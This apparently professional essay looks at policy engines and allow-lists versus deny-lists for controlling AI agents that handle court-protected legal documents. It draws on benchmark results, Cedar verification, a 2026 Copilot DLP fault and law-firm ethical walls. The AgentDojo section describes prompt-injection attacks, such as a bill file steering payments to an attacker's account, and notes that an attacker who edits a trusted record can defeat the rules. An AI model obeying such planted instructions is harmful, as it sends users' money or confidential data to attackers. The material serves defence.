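| State-changing calls that broke the policy | 66.3% | 2.6% | 30.8% | 6.9% |
| State-changing calls made | 353 | 116 | 611 | 582 |
| Runs that completed the task | 39.2% | 47.6% | 52.4% | 50.2% |
| Runs that completed it with no violation | 32.4% | 47.6% | 41.0% | 47.8% |

The agent's most common violation was changing something without asking the customer first, so the size of the improvement depends on whether one "yes" covers several announced changes or only the next one. The table counts a "yes" as covering only the next change. If it covers several, violations still fell from 36.8% to 2.6% for the airline and from 13.6% to 5.3% for the retailer.

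The airline agent also made only a third as many changes under NOMOS, so part of the improvement came from doing less. Its task completion rate still rose from 39.2% to 47.6%. That rise could be chance, but the agent became significantly better at completing the same task two, three or four times in a row. The small fall in retail could also be chance. With Llama-3.3-70B as the agent, the same airline rules cut violations from 86.9% to 7.1%.

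The 40 violations that remained in retail are the most useful result for a law firm. Of these, 21 broke one of two clauses for which the compiler had written no rule. One clause limits which card can receive a refund, and the other concerns exchanging an item for the same item. The hand-written rules used to count violations also missed both clauses. Yu and colleagues found the gap only after having another model review a sample of calls and checking the disagreements against the transcripts. Correcting the count raised the retail violation rate under NOMOS from 3.3% to 6.9%.

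### AgentDojo and rules drawn from the user's request

τ²-bench has no attackers. AgentDojo, which earlier sections cited for its attack results, combines ordinary tasks in simulated banking, Slack, travel and office software with instructions planted in the material that the agent reads. It measures how often the attacker's goal comes about and how often the agent still completes the user's task.

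AgentDojo has no written policies, so Yu and colleagues wrote a one-page policy for each setting. NOMOS compiled the banking policy into three rules: the agent may send money only to someone the user has named, has paid before, or has received money from; a new password must come from the user; and the agent may not make a change that nobody asked for.

They compared NOMOS with Progent, a policy engine whose automatic version has a model write rules for each user request. Both ran on the same banking tasks with the same agent model:

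| | Attacks that succeeded | Tasks completed under attack | Tasks completed with no attack |
|---|---|---|---|
| No engine | 46.5% | 64.9% | 79.2% |
| Progent, automatic rules | 5.6% | 52.1% | 62.5% |
| NOMOS | 0.0% | 67.4% | 70.8% |

The difference in successful attacks is mostly due to the source of the rules. In one task the user asks the agent to pay the bill in a file called "bill-december-2023.txt". The request doesn't mention an account number, so a rule based on the request can't limit who gets the money, and a payment to the attacker's account goes through. Two bill-paying tasks accounted for 12 of the 16 successful attacks on Progent, and refunds to people the user hadn't named accounted for the other four. The NOMOS rule came from the bank's policy, so it blocked the attacker's account however the user phrased the request. It also blocked the legitimate payment for the December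 bill, because the correct account number appeared only in that file.

The restriction on AEO documents has to come from the court order. The request is an even worse source of rules for these documents, because in it the partner names the general counsel as the recipient. The NOMOS banking rule would have the same problem, since it treats anyone the user names as trusted.

The comparison is small, with 288 attacked runs for each system but only 16 different ordinary tasks, each run three times. Progent's loss of 16.7 points on ordinary tasks is statistically significant, but NOMOS's loss of 8.3 points and the gap between the two systems could be due to chance. Yu and colleagues also revised their banking policy after seeing that its first version blocked ordinary work, which makes the 70.8% a little too favorable. They tested only the automatic version of Progent because Progent's public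 code doesn't include the hand-written rules.

The planted instructions still had some effect, even though no attack succeeded. In 8 of the 288 runs, the agent made a payment the attacker had asked for but sent it to somebody the user had dealt with before, which the policy allowed.

The other settings show how much such rules can cost:

| | Attacks that succeeded, before and after NOMOS | Ordinary tasks completed, before and after |
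|---|---|---|
| Slack | 70.5% → 0.0% | 90.5% → 14.3% |
| Office software | 7.3% → 0.0% | 87.5% → 65.0% |
| Travel | 10.0% → 3.6% | 75.0% → 70.0% |

Ordinary work on Slack mostly involves reading a message and then acting on a channel or link it mentions. The rules allowed only targets that the user had named, so they blocked this work along with the attacks. A litigation agent would often have the same problem, because a partner who writes "send this to our damages expert" expects it to find the address in the file. An approved list maintained by lawyers should avoid most of the problem, since it allows the expert's address even if the partner never typed it. Yu and colleagues haven't tested such a list, but they warn that an attacker who can add an entry to a trusted record can defeat any rule that relies on it, so only the lawyers should be able to edit the list.

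### Checking the rules with Cedar's automated analysis

RESOLVE needs only the rules, the tool list and two tables. Cedar, the rule language in the earlier examples, allows a more thorough check. According to AWS's *Introducing Cedar Analysis*, the Cedar Analysis tool translates a set of rules into a mathematical formula and gives it to a solver, a program that searches for a request that makes the formula true. It therefore covers every possible request, not only the ones a tester thought of. AWS has also proved that the translation is correct.

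The analysis finds faults within a rule set, and AWS gives examples from an online shop:

- One rule permits refunds only when the customer's tier is "Gold" and also "Platinum". No customer can be both, so the rule never permits anything. The writer meant "or".
- Another permits a discount when the order is for at least 100 items or for fewer than 100, which is every order.
- A third permits gold customers to get refunds under $100, but a separate rule forbids them any refund under $500, so the permission has no effect.

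It can also compare two versions of a rule set and report whether the new one is equivalent, more permissive, less permissive or a mixture. In AWS's example, a photo-sharing site splits one long rule into three shorter ones and moves the block on private photos into a rule of its own. The comparison shows that the new version is less permissive, although the two look the same. Owners can no longer see their own private photos, because in Cedar a forbid rule overrides any permit rule.

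For a law firm, the more worrying edits are those that loosen a rule. Suppose an engineer assumes that the restrictions end with the lawsuit and adds a line to the AEO rule:

```
forbid  anyone, export, any document
  when    document.is_AEO == true
  and     case.is_open == true            (new line)
  unless  every recipient is in case.AEO_approved
```

An extra condition makes the ban apply less often, even though it looks like added caution. With the blanket permit in place, the comparison would show that the export rules have become more permissive, but not that the change is wrong. To recognize the error, someone has to know that under the Northern District of California's template, the duty of confidentiality continues after the case ends.

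AgentCore runs these checks whenever a customer adds a rule. According to AWS's *Policy create and update*, it tests the new rule together with all the existing ones and always rejects a rule that names a nonexistent tool. By default, it also rejects a rule that is too permissive or has no effect, but customers can override this. The blanket permit that turns AgentCore into a deny-list would probably count as too permissive, so a firm may have to override the check to install it.

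### Prohibitions that nobody wrote

None of these checks can find a missing prohibition. If the firm never wrote a rule against using AEO material in another matter, the omission creates no contradiction or faulty rule for the solver to find. Cedar's analysis can test rules against a requirement, but only after someone has written that requirement down.

In *AutoCedar*, Vatsa, Shome and colleagues (2026) try to record those requirements before a model writes any rules. Their system breaks a policy document into small statements, and a reviewer approves each one. The system then uses the approved statements to calculate "floors", which are requests the finished rules must allow, and "ceilings", which limit what the rules may allow. For the licence agreement, a floor would be that outside counsel can receive it, and the ceiling would be the order's list of recipients. A model then writes the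 Cedar rules, and the solver checks them against the floors and ceilings. If a check fails, the system prompts the model to tighten or loosen the rules and, if the solver has one, includes an example of a request the rules handled wrongly.

Vatsa and colleagues tested this on 200 written requirements for which they already had correct rules. The system finished 197, and all 197 passed their checks. It got 178 of the 200 right, compared with 132 for a model that wrote the rules directly, without checks. Of the 19 policies that passed but differed from the correct rules, 17 allowed access that should have been denied, because the floor itself required that access.

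In one of their examples, a musician's policy lets "band members" download her album. If the system records each user's role only as "band member", a member of any band can download it, and later checks won't detect the error. A law firm could run the same risk with the role "outside counsel". In the template, the term means counsel in this lawsuit, but a role that says only "outside counsel" would also admit the lawyers from the client's other cases.

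AutoCedar also checks only the kinds of action that the document mentions. That is fairly safe when Cedar denies by default, as it usually does, but under a blanket permit the engine would allow the other actions without the verifier ever checking them.

A simple precaution is to list every clause of the order next to the rule that enforces it. NOMOS and AutoCedar both keep the link between each rule and its source sentence, so software can produce most of this list. In Yu and colleagues' retail test, the compiler proposed rules for only 8 of the policy's 12 sections. Some sections may not need a rule, but a lawyer should check any clause without one. The list will reveal a forgotten clause, but not a tool that nobody realised could export a document.

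### Replaying past tool calls

Formal checks are also little help in predicting whether the rules will interfere with ordinary work. The simplest way to find out is to run the rules on a record of what agents did before the rules existed and see which actions would have been blocked.

Yu and colleagues do this for each combination of rule and tool. They look only at runs in which the agent completed its task, and flag any combination where the rule would have refused at least 90% of the calls. In a telecom test, the policy required the agent to check that a bill is overdue before sending a payment request. The compiler reversed this and banned payment requests while a bill is overdue. The rule passed every check in RESOLVE, but in the replay it refused 47 of 49 payment requests. It also applied to the tool that restores a phone line, where it refused none of 44 calls. The team could therefore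 remove the rule from the payment tool and keep it on the other.

The 90% threshold catches rules that are completely backwards but misses rules that are wrong only some of the time, such as the faulty basic economy rule. A law firm would do better to have a lawyer read a sample of the refusals for every rule. The firm should also check which tools the record covers, because a tool that no agent used in the recorded runs will show no refusals.

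Replay can't show what the agent would have done after a refusal. The recorded agent carries on as if nothing had been blocked, whereas a live agent might ask for confirmation and try again. This makes some replay results hard to interpret. *Autoformalization of Agent Instructions into Policy-as-Code* (Mondl, Maisel and Brock, 2026) used a model to turn an 88-rule policy for medical records into Cedar rules, then tested the rules by replaying recorded runs from MedAgentBench, a benchmark for agents that work with patient records. The rules blocked 253 of the 259 ordinary runs in which the agent tried to change a record.

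Mondl and colleagues take the high figure as evidence that their rules cover more of the policy than an earlier hand-written set. They may be right, since two of the rules that fired most often required the agent to restate the patient's identity and get confirmation, and an agent could learn to do both. But they measured how much the rules block, not whether the agent can still do its job, so a hospital couldn't tell from these numbers whether the policy is thorough or unusable. They also warn that developers tend to switch protection off entirely when the rules are too narrow.

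A firm can run a similar test on live work, because AgentCore has a LOG_ONLY mode for single rules as well as for the whole engine. According to AWS's *Test a policy in LOG_ONLY mode*, the engine counts how many decisions the new rule would have changed. AWS treats a steady zero as a sign that the rule won't block current traffic. For an AEO rule, zero might also mean that somebody misspelled the label and the rule never applies, so the firm should also send a few test requests that the rule ought to refuse.

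A rule in LOG_ONLY mode blocks nothing, so the firm should first try a new rule on recorded calls, then keep the old rule active while testing the replacement on live work.

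## Why deny-lists let through actions nobody listed

Replaying old tool calls tests a rule only against tools that agents already had. Vendors keep adding new tools, and under a deny-list an agent can use each one as soon as it arrives. Careful drafting reduces this weakness but can't remove it, because a deny-list allows any action it doesn't list.

### The gap

Let A be the set of all actions an agent could take, H the harmful ones, and D the ones the rules deny. A deny-list permits everything in A that isn't in D, written A ∖ D. The harmful actions among these are its gap:

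```
gap           = H ∖ D     harmful, but no rule denies it
over-blocking = D ∖ H     denied, but harmless
```

To close the gap, the firm has to think of every action in H. An allow-list permits only the actions in a set P. A harmful action gets through only if it is in H ∩ P, which means somebody permitted it by mistake.

Suppose a vendor adds a harmful action that no rule mentions. The action is in neither D nor P, so the deny-list's gap grows by one while H ∩ P stays the same.

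H can also grow when the tools don't change. If the opponent stamps a document late, or an approved expert takes a job with a competitor, an email that used to be lawful becomes a breach. Refusing by default protects a firm against new tools, but an allow-list can still let this email through if the action was added to P before the facts changed.

### A platform with twelve tools

In this example, a small document platform gives an agent twelve tools. The agent is handling the plaintiff's AEO licence agreement on a task for the client's general counsel. The document and recipient stay the same throughout, so each tool stands for one action. The model runs on the firm's own machines, so opening the file discloses nothing to an AI provider.

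| Tools that can't export | Tools that can export | Named in the deny rules? |
|---|---|---|
| Search | Send email | Yes |
| Open | Create share link | Yes |
| Summarise | Post to client portal | No |
| Compare versions | Send calendar invitation | No |
| Rename | File on the public docket | No |
| Add private note | | |
| Look up deadline | | |

The rules name the two tools that everybody thinks of. A calendar invitation is easier to forget, although its description goes to everyone invited. Then the vendor releases an update with a thirteenth tool, "Send for e-signature", which is the sixth that can export. Compare the deny-list with an allow-list that permits only the seven tools in the first column:

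| | Before the update | After the update |
|---|---|---|
| Possible actions (A) | 12 | 13 |
| Harmful actions (H) | 5 | 6 |
| Denied actions (D) | 2 | 2 |
| Deny-list permits | 10, of which 3 harmful | 11, of which 4 harmful |
| Allow-list permits | 7, of which 0 harmful | 7, of which 0 harmful |

The deny-list became less safe even though nobody edited a rule. The allow-list blocked the new tool, but the drawback of blocking by default is that it would have done so even if the tool only counted words.

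The AEO rule worked out earlier has the same weakness, since it covers only the tools on its "export" list.

Microsoft's Power Platform, a service for building apps, automated workflows and agents, offers the same choice as a setting. It reaches other services through connectors, each of which contains actions. An example in Microsoft's *Connector action control* blocks two actions of a weather connector and allows the rest, then allows one action of a GitHub connector and blocks the rest. The setting also applies to actions added to a connector later, so a new weather action would work immediately and a new GitHub action wouldn't.

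michev.info's *Power platform DLP gets advanced granular controls* describes an administrator switching off link-sharing for OneDrive, Microsoft's file storage. This takes two entries, because the connector has one action called "Create share link" and another called "Create share link by path". The default for future actions is to allow them, so if Microsoft added a third way to create a link, users would have it until the administrator noticed.

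Power Platform's older system has a compromise for whole connectors. Administrators sort connectors into "Business", "Non-business" and "Blocked" groups, and nobody can build an app or workflow that combines a Business connector with a Non-business one. Microsoft recommends putting new connectors in the Non-business group until someone has reviewed them. If a law firm's document store is in the Business group, people can try out a new connector but can't build a workflow that feeds it documents from the store. This seems a sensible default, provided somebody has put the store in the Business group.

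Microsoft went further in June 2026, when it released Advanced Connector Policies. According to SAPinsider, these replace the older system with allow-lists. They block every connector that an administrator hasn't listed, including new ones. A product notice carried by itelio says the platform checks both when somebody builds a workflow and when the workflow runs. The change suggests that Microsoft, which has a very large number of connectors to govern, found the older default hard to defend, but it doesn't prove that allow-lists leak less in practice.

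### The odds of covering every route

A careful team can still miss something when the list is long. Suppose a firm has 20 export routes, and for each one there is a 95% chance that its rules cover it. If the chances are independent, the probability that the rules cover all 20 is

```
0.95^20 ≈ 0.36
```

so the firm probably has at least one open route. With 5 routes the figure is 0.77, and with 40 it is 0.13. To have a 95% chance of covering all 20, the firm would need to be about 99.7% sure of each.

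These numbers are illustrative, and their weakest assumption is that misses are independent. A team that forgets one obscure tool may well forget similar ones, so some firms would have more misses and others none. If the misses always occurred together, the chance of complete coverage could be as high as 0.95. Either way, the average number of uncovered routes is one, since 20 × 0.05 = 1.

Chen and Lin (2026) found in *One Goal, Many Commands* that 69.0–98.6% of 1,709 deny-lists for command-line agents did not fully block the operations they targeted. A command line offers far more actions than a document platform, so a law firm shouldn't expect the same percentage, but it has little reason to assume its own list is complete.

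### Why a mistaken permission lasts longer

In 1975, the computer scientists Jerome Saltzer and Michael Schroeder made the classic case for refusing access by default. They called the principle "fail-safe defaults" and credited it to E. Glaser, who had suggested it ten years earlier. They argued that a system should deny access unless a listed condition grants it, because the designers of any large system will fail to think properly about some of the objects in it, and it is safer to deny access to those.

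Saltzer and Schroeder also compared the effects of mistakes in access rules. A mistake in a rule that grants access tends to refuse someone who should have got in, and that person soon complains. A mistake in a rule that excludes people tends to let someone in, and it may go unnoticed because normal use seldom includes attempts at improper access. They also argued that to show a system prevents all unauthorised use, its designers have to show that they anticipated every threat. For a deny-list, that means knowing all of H.

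In the Samsung case, the associate noticed the bad redaction only nine months later. If a server had wrongly refused the upload, the associate would have known that same night.

AI agents weaken one step of this reasoning. In 1975, the person the computer refused was generally the one who wanted the file. An agent now sits between the user and the computer, and it may leave a refused document out of its summary without saying so. A partner reading that summary won't report a mistaken refusal they never saw. A firm that relies on users to notice these mistakes therefore needs the engine to tell them about each refusal, the reason for it and whom to contact. Microsoft took a step towards this in November, when it began letting organisations put their own compliance links in the error message that appears when a rule stops its Copilot assistant from using content (Redmond, 2026, *DLP for Copilot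 Adds Custom Access Messages*).

In *Is ‘deny access’ a valid ‘fail-safe default’ principle for building security*, Massacci argues that the fail-safe default principle may no longer be enough for connected cars and planes, where denying access can itself be dangerous. The nearest equivalent in litigation is probably the urgent notice that a firm must send its opponent after a leak. An engine might refuse that email because it describes an AEO document, but a lawyer can send it manually, so a wrong refusal delays the notice by a few minutes. Saltzer and Schroeder's argument still seems right for AEO documents, because a leak is much harder to undo than a refusal.

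### The Copilot fault of early 2026

A firm can write the right deny rule and still have a leak. Microsoft 365 Copilot is an AI assistant that searches and summarises an organisation's emails and files. Administrators can keep it away from sensitive material with data loss prevention (DLP) rules, which are deny rules that check labels. A typical rule stops Copilot from processing any email or document labelled "Confidential".

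In early 2026 Copilot Chat summarised some of these emails anyway. Microsoft 365 for IT Pros' *Code Error Allowed Copilot Chat to Expose Confidential Information* (2026) gives the sequence:

- On 21 January, customers first reported the problem.
- On 3 February, Microsoft issued an advisory that blamed a "code issue". Copilot was picking up labelled items in two folders, Sent Items and Drafts. Other folders didn't appear to have the fault.
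- On 10 February, Microsoft said that a fix was rolling out.

Nobody outside Microsoft seems to know when the fault began. Knutsson (2026), in *Why the Microsoft 365 Copilot bug matters for data security*, dates it from 21 January, but customers first reported it that day, so it may have started earlier. Microsoft hasn't disclosed how many organisations it affected.

The blogger at Microsoft 365 for IT Pros writes about these rules for a living. His own system had the fault, and he learned of it from a reader's comment. The fix had arrived by the time he tested Copilot. He sent a labelled email about an invented "Project Bunny" and asked Copilot about it, and Copilot replied that it had found an internal reference but couldn't disclose the content. He also pointed out that Microsoft could easily have tested the Sent Items folder before release, since confidential emails end up there.

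For a law firm, Sent Items would be one of the worst folders to miss. It holds every email the firm has sent to its experts and co-counsel, including any with AEO attachments.

Microsoft told ITPro that the fault "did not provide anyone access to information they weren't already authorized to see". It said that Copilot hadn't behaved as intended, but that Microsoft's access controls and data protection policies "remained intact". It also said it had deployed a configuration update worldwide.

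The first claim is plausible, since the user had written the emails, but it matters less under a protective order. The partner may read the AEO licence, but the reason to keep it from an assistant is to stop its terms from appearing in the assistant's next draft, which may be a letter to the client. The claim that the policies remained intact is true only of the settings, because the rule was still there but had no effect on two folders.

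### Missing rules and unenforced rules

The set notation can separate this failure from a missing rule. Let E be the actions that the engine actually refuses, and assume that it refuses nothing outside D. The harmful actions that get through are then

```
H ∖ E  =  (H ∖ D)  ∪  ((H ∩ D) ∖ E)
          no rule      a rule, not enforced
```

The Copilot fault belongs to the second part. Adding rules wouldn't have helped, because the existing rule already covered the emails. An allow-list might not have helped either, because it has no effect on a folder if the software never checks that folder against it. Another of Saltzer and Schroeder's principles, "complete mediation", requires the system to check every access to every object.

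Some of Copilot's other omissions were deliberate product limits. According to Microsoft's documentation, these rules covered only emails sent on or after 1 January 2025 and files stored in SharePoint or OneDrive. They didn't cover calendar invitations. A rule that appears to exclude everything labelled "Confidential" would therefore have missed a labelled email from 2024. In a lawsuit that began in 2023, much of the correspondence could predate the cutoff.

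A firm has to look for each kind of failure in a different place:

| Failure | Example | How to find it | Who can repair it |
|---|---|---|---|
| No rule | The firm labels its AEO files but never tells Copilot to skip that label | Compare the rules with the court order | The firm |
| Rule beyond the product's scope | A labelled email from 2024 | Read the vendor's documentation | The vendor, unless the firm moves the material |
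| Rule not enforced | A labelled email in Sent Items, January 2026 | Test with a labelled document | The vendor |

As a last, simple test, the firm can put a harmless document with an AEO label and a unique invented phrase in every folder and store the agent can reach, then ask the agent about each phrase every night. If the agent ever returns a phrase, enforcement has failed where that document is stored. This test would have revealed the Copilot fault the first night it ran, while a review of the rules would have found nothing wrong.

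A new rule may also take a while to start working. According to Microsoft's documentation, a changed rule can take up to four hours to reach Copilot, but it can take longer. Redmond (2026), in *Why Some DLP Policies Need Days to Start Working*, describes a long wait while testing new rules on sharing and on Copilot's use of external email. During that time, the administrator sees a rule that isn't yet protecting anything. When a firm adds a prohibition for a new tool, it should keep the tool disconnected until a test request is refused.

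### Labels on files outside the cloud

In 2026 Microsoft closed one of the gaps in scope, which was another case of the missing-attribute problem. Microsoft's *DLP policies will be able to block Copilot processing of sensitivity‑labeled files* (2026) explains that the label-checking service used to look up labels through a file's SharePoint or OneDrive address. A Word document saved on a laptop has no such address, so the service couldn't find its label, and Copilot could process the document despite the rule.

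After the change, Word, Excel or PowerPoint passes the label directly to the service, so the rule works wherever the file is stored, and customers didn't have to rewrite anything. Microsoft planned to begin the rollout in mid-April, and Microsoft (2026) listed the change as launched by 17 July.

This is an improvement for lawyers, who often save a working copy to a laptop before a hearing. It covers only those three programs, though, and the check now depends on the program reporting the label correctly. It also does not cover unlabelled copies.

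The change also shows how a deny-list can fail even when nobody forgot a rule. The administrator wrote "don't process Confidential files" and reasonably took it to mean all of them, but D did not cover those outside the two cloud stores.

### Rules on effects

One fix is to write rules about what a tool does instead of what it is called. A rule against "exporting AEO documents" applies to the new e-signature tool as soon as someone classifies that tool as an export. The firm classifies each tool once, and every export rule can use the result. If the rules listed tools by name, someone would have to find and edit each export rule to add the new tool.

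Products have started to supply such classifications. The Model Context Protocol (MCP), a common standard for connecting agents to tools, lets a tool carry hints about whether it only reads data, can destroy anything, or deals with outside entities. StackOne's *MCP Tool Annotations* (2026) describes a service that computes these hints automatically from each action's declared effect (read, write, delete, search or execute) when it registers the tool.

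None of those five effects is "export". Sending an email and renaming a file might both count as writing, and a web search that sends a phrase from the licence to a search company would count as searching. The hint about outside entities is closer to export, but Model Context Protocol (2026) notes that "external" can mean outside the company network or outside a single machine, depending on where the tool runs. A client portal on the firm's own servers might count as internal even though the client reads it. The firm therefore needs its own export tag, based on who can see the result.

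A tool call's effects also depend on its arguments. Adding a colleague on the case to a shared folder is harmless, but adding the general counsel breaches the protective order. The engine can use a tag on the tool to decide when to check the recipients, but it still has to check them.

### A required tag on every tool

Rules on effects move the gap from the rules to the tags, because an untagged export tool escapes them all. The firm can fix this by treating any tool without a tag as an export:

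```
forbid  anyone, any tool, any document
  unless  tool has is_export and tool.is_export == false
  unless  document has is_AEO and document.is_AEO == false
  unless  the call has at least one recipient,
          and every recipient is in case.AEO_approved
```

When someone adds the e-signature tool without a tag, the engine blocks it from sending the licence to the general counsel but still lets it send Attorneys' Eyes Only (AEO) documents to approved people. Tagging the tool as an export later doesn't change either result.

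The words "at least one recipient" fix a flaw in the simpler versions of the rule. If a call names no recipients, "every recipient is approved" is true because no recipient is unapproved. A tool that publishes a page or creates an open link may name no recipients, so without those words the exception would lift the prohibition for the calls with the largest audience.

MCP's defaults are similarly cautious. A program should assume that an untagged tool can change or destroy things and reach the outside world. But tags are optional, many tools lack them, and programs vary in how strictly they apply the defaults. Tags can also be wrong, so under the standard, programs should not rely on tags from untrusted sources. In the toy platform, tagging "Send for e-signature" as a non-export would fully reopen the gap. Someone at the firm should try the tool before setting its tag, instead of copying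 the vendor's.

A deny-list with a required tag is already partly an allow-list, because it lets AEO documents pass only through tools that somebody has classified as harmless or to people somebody has approved. It still works as a deny-list for documents known to be unrestricted, which the agent can send with any tool. For most firms, these are probably the right documents to be permissive about.

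### One exit for every export

The firm can also reduce the number of routes by letting only one release service on the platform send documents out, instead of five separate tools. The email, portal and filing tools would pass their documents to this service. It would check the label, the recipients and the purpose, then send the document and record what it sent.

If each route has a 95% chance of being covered, the chance of complete coverage is 0.95 with one route and 0.77 with five independent routes. The bigger advantage of a single route is that the firm can enforce it below the level of the rules. If the firm's network accepts outgoing traffic only from the release service, a new tool can't send anything out until an engineer connects it. MCP's maintainers also recommend this kind of control. They write that a tag can't guarantee that a tool won't send data out, and that such a guarantee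 should come from network controls or sandboxing (running the tool in a sealed environment).

Some exports never cross the network boundary, such as giving the general counsel access to a folder or copying a clause into the firm's bank of precedents. The release service would also have to control permission changes and transfers between cases. If the model runs on a provider's servers, data also leaves through the connection to the provider, which needs its own check.

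A single exit also concentrates the risk. Saltzer and Schroeder warned against mechanisms that all users share, because a flaw in one affects everybody, and the Copilot fault reached multiple organisations through one piece of shared code. But one exit is much easier to test every night than twenty. A single exit is the strongest of these repairs, although a firm that buys its agent from a vendor may not be able to install one. The required tag takes less work, and a firm can adopt it in an afternoon if its engine can read tags.

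### What deny rules are still good for

Deny rules remain useful once they no longer have to describe everything harmful. Suppose the engine refuses by default, permits the actions in P, and lets a prohibition override any permission, as Cedar does. The harmful actions that get through are then

```
(H ∩ P) ∖ D
```

A forgotten prohibition now matters only if somebody has also permitted the same action by mistake. If each of the 20 routes in the earlier illustration has a 5% chance of a missing prohibition and an independent 5% chance of a mistaken permission, the probability of both errors on a given route is 0.0025. The chance that all 20 routes are safe then rises from 0.36 to about 0.95. The real benefit would be smaller, because a lawyer who misreads the order may make both mistakes.

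For this purpose the list should be short. A litigation team might need only four prohibitions:

- No AEO material goes to anyone outside the case's approved list.
- No AEO material goes to an AI provider that the case's lawyers haven't approved.
- No AEO material goes on the public docket unless a lawyer has recorded the permission or ruling that allows it.
- The agent doesn't open, search or export a privileged document that the opponent has recalled.

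No permit can override a deny rule, but a lawyer can still add a cleared expert to the approved list.

A partner can read four prohibitions in a minute and compare them with the order. Each prohibition should be recorded with the clause it enforces, the lawyer responsible for it, and a few test requests that the engine must refuse. Testing all four on each of six export tools takes 24 requests. A list that has grown to 200 entries, one for each tool and each incident, is much harder to check, and people can easily assume it is complete because it is long.

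## Allow-lists and the work they block

An engine that refuses by default needs a permission for everything the agent is supposed to do. For the plaintiff's AEO licence agreement, a firm could replace the blanket permit and the export ban with three rules:

```
1. permit  anyone, search or open or summarise, any document

2. permit  anyone, send email, any document
     when    document.is_AEO == true
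     and     document.is_privileged == false
     and     the email has at least one recipient,
             and every recipient is in case.AEO_approved

3. permit  anyone, send email, any document
     when    document.is_AEO == false
     and     document.is_privileged == false
```

Rule 1 assumes that the case's lawyers have approved the AI provider. Rules 2 and 3 cover only email, so the agent can't export anything by another route. Both email rules depend on labels, so the engine refuses to send unlabeled documents.

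The rules also don't cover emailing privileged documents, so the agent can't send the client advice from the client's own lawyers until someone complains and the firm adds a fourth permit.

The table compares this allow-list with two deny-lists, each with a blanket permit. One bans emailing AEO documents to the client. The other bans the known export tools from sending AEO documents to anyone outside the approved list.

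| Request to send the AEO licence | Deny-list naming the client | Deny-list containing the approved list | Allow-list |
|---|---|---|---|
| New e-signature tool, to the general counsel | Permit, a breach | Permit, a breach | Refuse |
| New e-signature tool, to outside counsel | Permit | Permit | Refuse, over-blocking |
| Email to the client's insurer | Permit, a breach | Refuse | Refuse |
| Email to an expert cleared today but not yet listed | Permit | Refuse, over-blocking | Refuse, over-blocking |
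| Email to the same expert once listed | Permit | Permit | Permit |

The last two columns differ only on the new tool, because both designs use the approved list of recipients.

### Lists of tools, recipients and documents

An allow-list can restrict which tools an agent uses, which documents it reads, or who receives the results. A system can be strict on one of these and open on another. For example, Harvey, which sells an AI platform to law firms, says its agent reads only the Vaults (stores of uploaded documents) attached to the current query or project, and can't modify, move or delete files. This is strict on documents and tools but leaves recipients open, because Harvey has no control over an answer that a lawyer pastes into an email.

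For the summary to the general counsel, the list of documents matters most, because the three rules above don't reliably stop an email whose text has no label. Limiting the task to the eleven harmless documents avoids the problem.

### Ethical walls

Law firms used both kinds of list long before they had agents. An ethical wall keeps certain people in a firm away from a matter's documents. Pereyra (2026), in *Agents and Ethical Walls*, traces the need for walls to the ABA's Model Rule 1.10, which generally extends each lawyer's duties to the whole firm but makes some exceptions for firms with sufficient walls. A firm might need a wall when a partner joins from a competitor and knows the secrets of a client on the other side of a matter.

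An inclusionary wall admits only named people, while an exclusionary wall admits everyone except named people. The Oregon State Bar Professional Liability Fund's *Imputed Conflicts Talk to the Wall* mentions a simple version of each. A firm can put a password on the case file and share the password only with the people working on the case, or use practice-management software to block specific users from certain cases.

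An exclusionary wall gives a new associate access unless someone remembers to block them, while an inclusionary wall denies access until someone grants it. An exclusionary wall is reasonable for a single known conflict, such as the partner from the competitor. A firm needs an inclusionary wall for an AEO order because the order specifies who may see the material.

Even then, a wall covers only people inside the firm. It can keep the licence agreement from a colleague in the corporate department, but it has no effect on an email to the client.

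### Where Harvey checks the wall

Intapp sells software that manages law firms' conflicts and ethical walls. Intapp says more than 70 of the 100 largest American firms (the Am Law 100) use its Walls product. Its integration with Harvey became generally available on 23 July 2026 and supports both inclusionary and exclusionary walls, according to Harvey's *Ethical Walls* (2026).

Intapp gives an example of the problem. A firm's document system correctly keeps a lawyer out of a matter. A colleague then copies documents from that matter into a shared AI workspace and invites the screened lawyer. The document system does not detect this.

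The integration addresses this by checking for walls when a user shares a conversation or a Vault. Harvey looks up the client matter attached to it and blocks the share if a wall bars the recipient from that matter. According to Harvey's release note, users encounter the walls only when they share, but if Intapp's records change after a share, Harvey typically cuts off the newly restricted user within minutes.

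Retrieval has a separate check. Harvey's *iManage Search* describes an early-access feature that lets agents search iManage, a document management system many firms use. The agent searches with the user's login, so iManage never returns a document that the user couldn't open there. Harvey therefore relies on iManage's permissions to restrict what the agent finds and on Intapp's walls to restrict what users share.

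The sharing check depends on a label, which is the matter a user attaches. Harvey's *Setting Up Intapp Walls for AI (For Admins)* describes two administrator settings, both off by default. The first turns on enforcement but leaves attaching a matter optional. The second requires users to attach a matter before sharing conversations, Vaults and review tables, but they can still share Spaces (Harvey's shared project areas), Workflow Agents and Playbooks without one.

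Harvey (2026) wrote in its launch announcement that it blocks a resource when it can't confirm access. That presumably doesn't help with a Space with no matter attached, since Harvey has no wall to compare it with. In that case, an inclusionary wall fails the same way a deny-list does on an unlabelled document. Folders synced from iManage get their matter number automatically, so the risk is mostly in files people upload by hand. A firm should turn on both switches and load documents by syncing.

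### Agents that work across matters

Pereyra, writing for Harvey four months before the release, called information barriers the most important unsolved problem in legal AI. He argued that agents change the problem. An agent chooses what to read, so it can breach a wall even if the lawyer never sees the result. It also remembers, so a fact it learns on Matter A can shape its later work on Matter B, across the wall. And it may read hundreds of documents in minutes, too many for a supervising lawyer to check.

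His remedy is to make each matter a hard boundary instead of a metadata tag, with checks on what the agent retrieves, keeps in context and produces. He also writes that document systems often fail open, granting access when permission is unclear and logging it for later. An agent should instead skip the document and flag the doubt. Harvey sells the product he is arguing for, but the memory problem is real.

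The July integration was incomplete by Pereyra's standard because its sharing check relied on the kind of tag he had warned about. In August, Harvey (2026) announced agents that open inside one matter's Space and take on its documents, permissions and walls. The company says client data never moves between Spaces. However, a separate feature called Memory works across a lawyer's Spaces and learns preferences, such as how to structure a summary, partly from the lawyer's edits. Harvey doesn't explain how Memory separates a preference from a client's secret when an edit contains both, for example when a lawyer corrects "5%" to "4.5%" in a draft about royalties. Lawyers can see what Memory has stored and turn it off. Turning it off seems wise on an AEO case until the firm has tested it.

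The user's permissions aren't enough to protect AEO material either. A partner may have lawful access to two clients' files, but the court order forbids using the plaintiff's licence for the second client. A firm can let the agent search everything the user can see in iManage, but the default, which limits each search to a chosen matter or folder, is the right choice for AEO material.

### Progent's allow-lists for each task

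A standing allow-list has to cover every task the agent might do, so it permits far more than any one of them needs. Shi, He and colleagues (2025), in *Progent*, instead have a language model write a new policy for each request. A rule has four parts:

```
effect      allow or forbid
tool        one named tool
when        conditions on the tool's arguments
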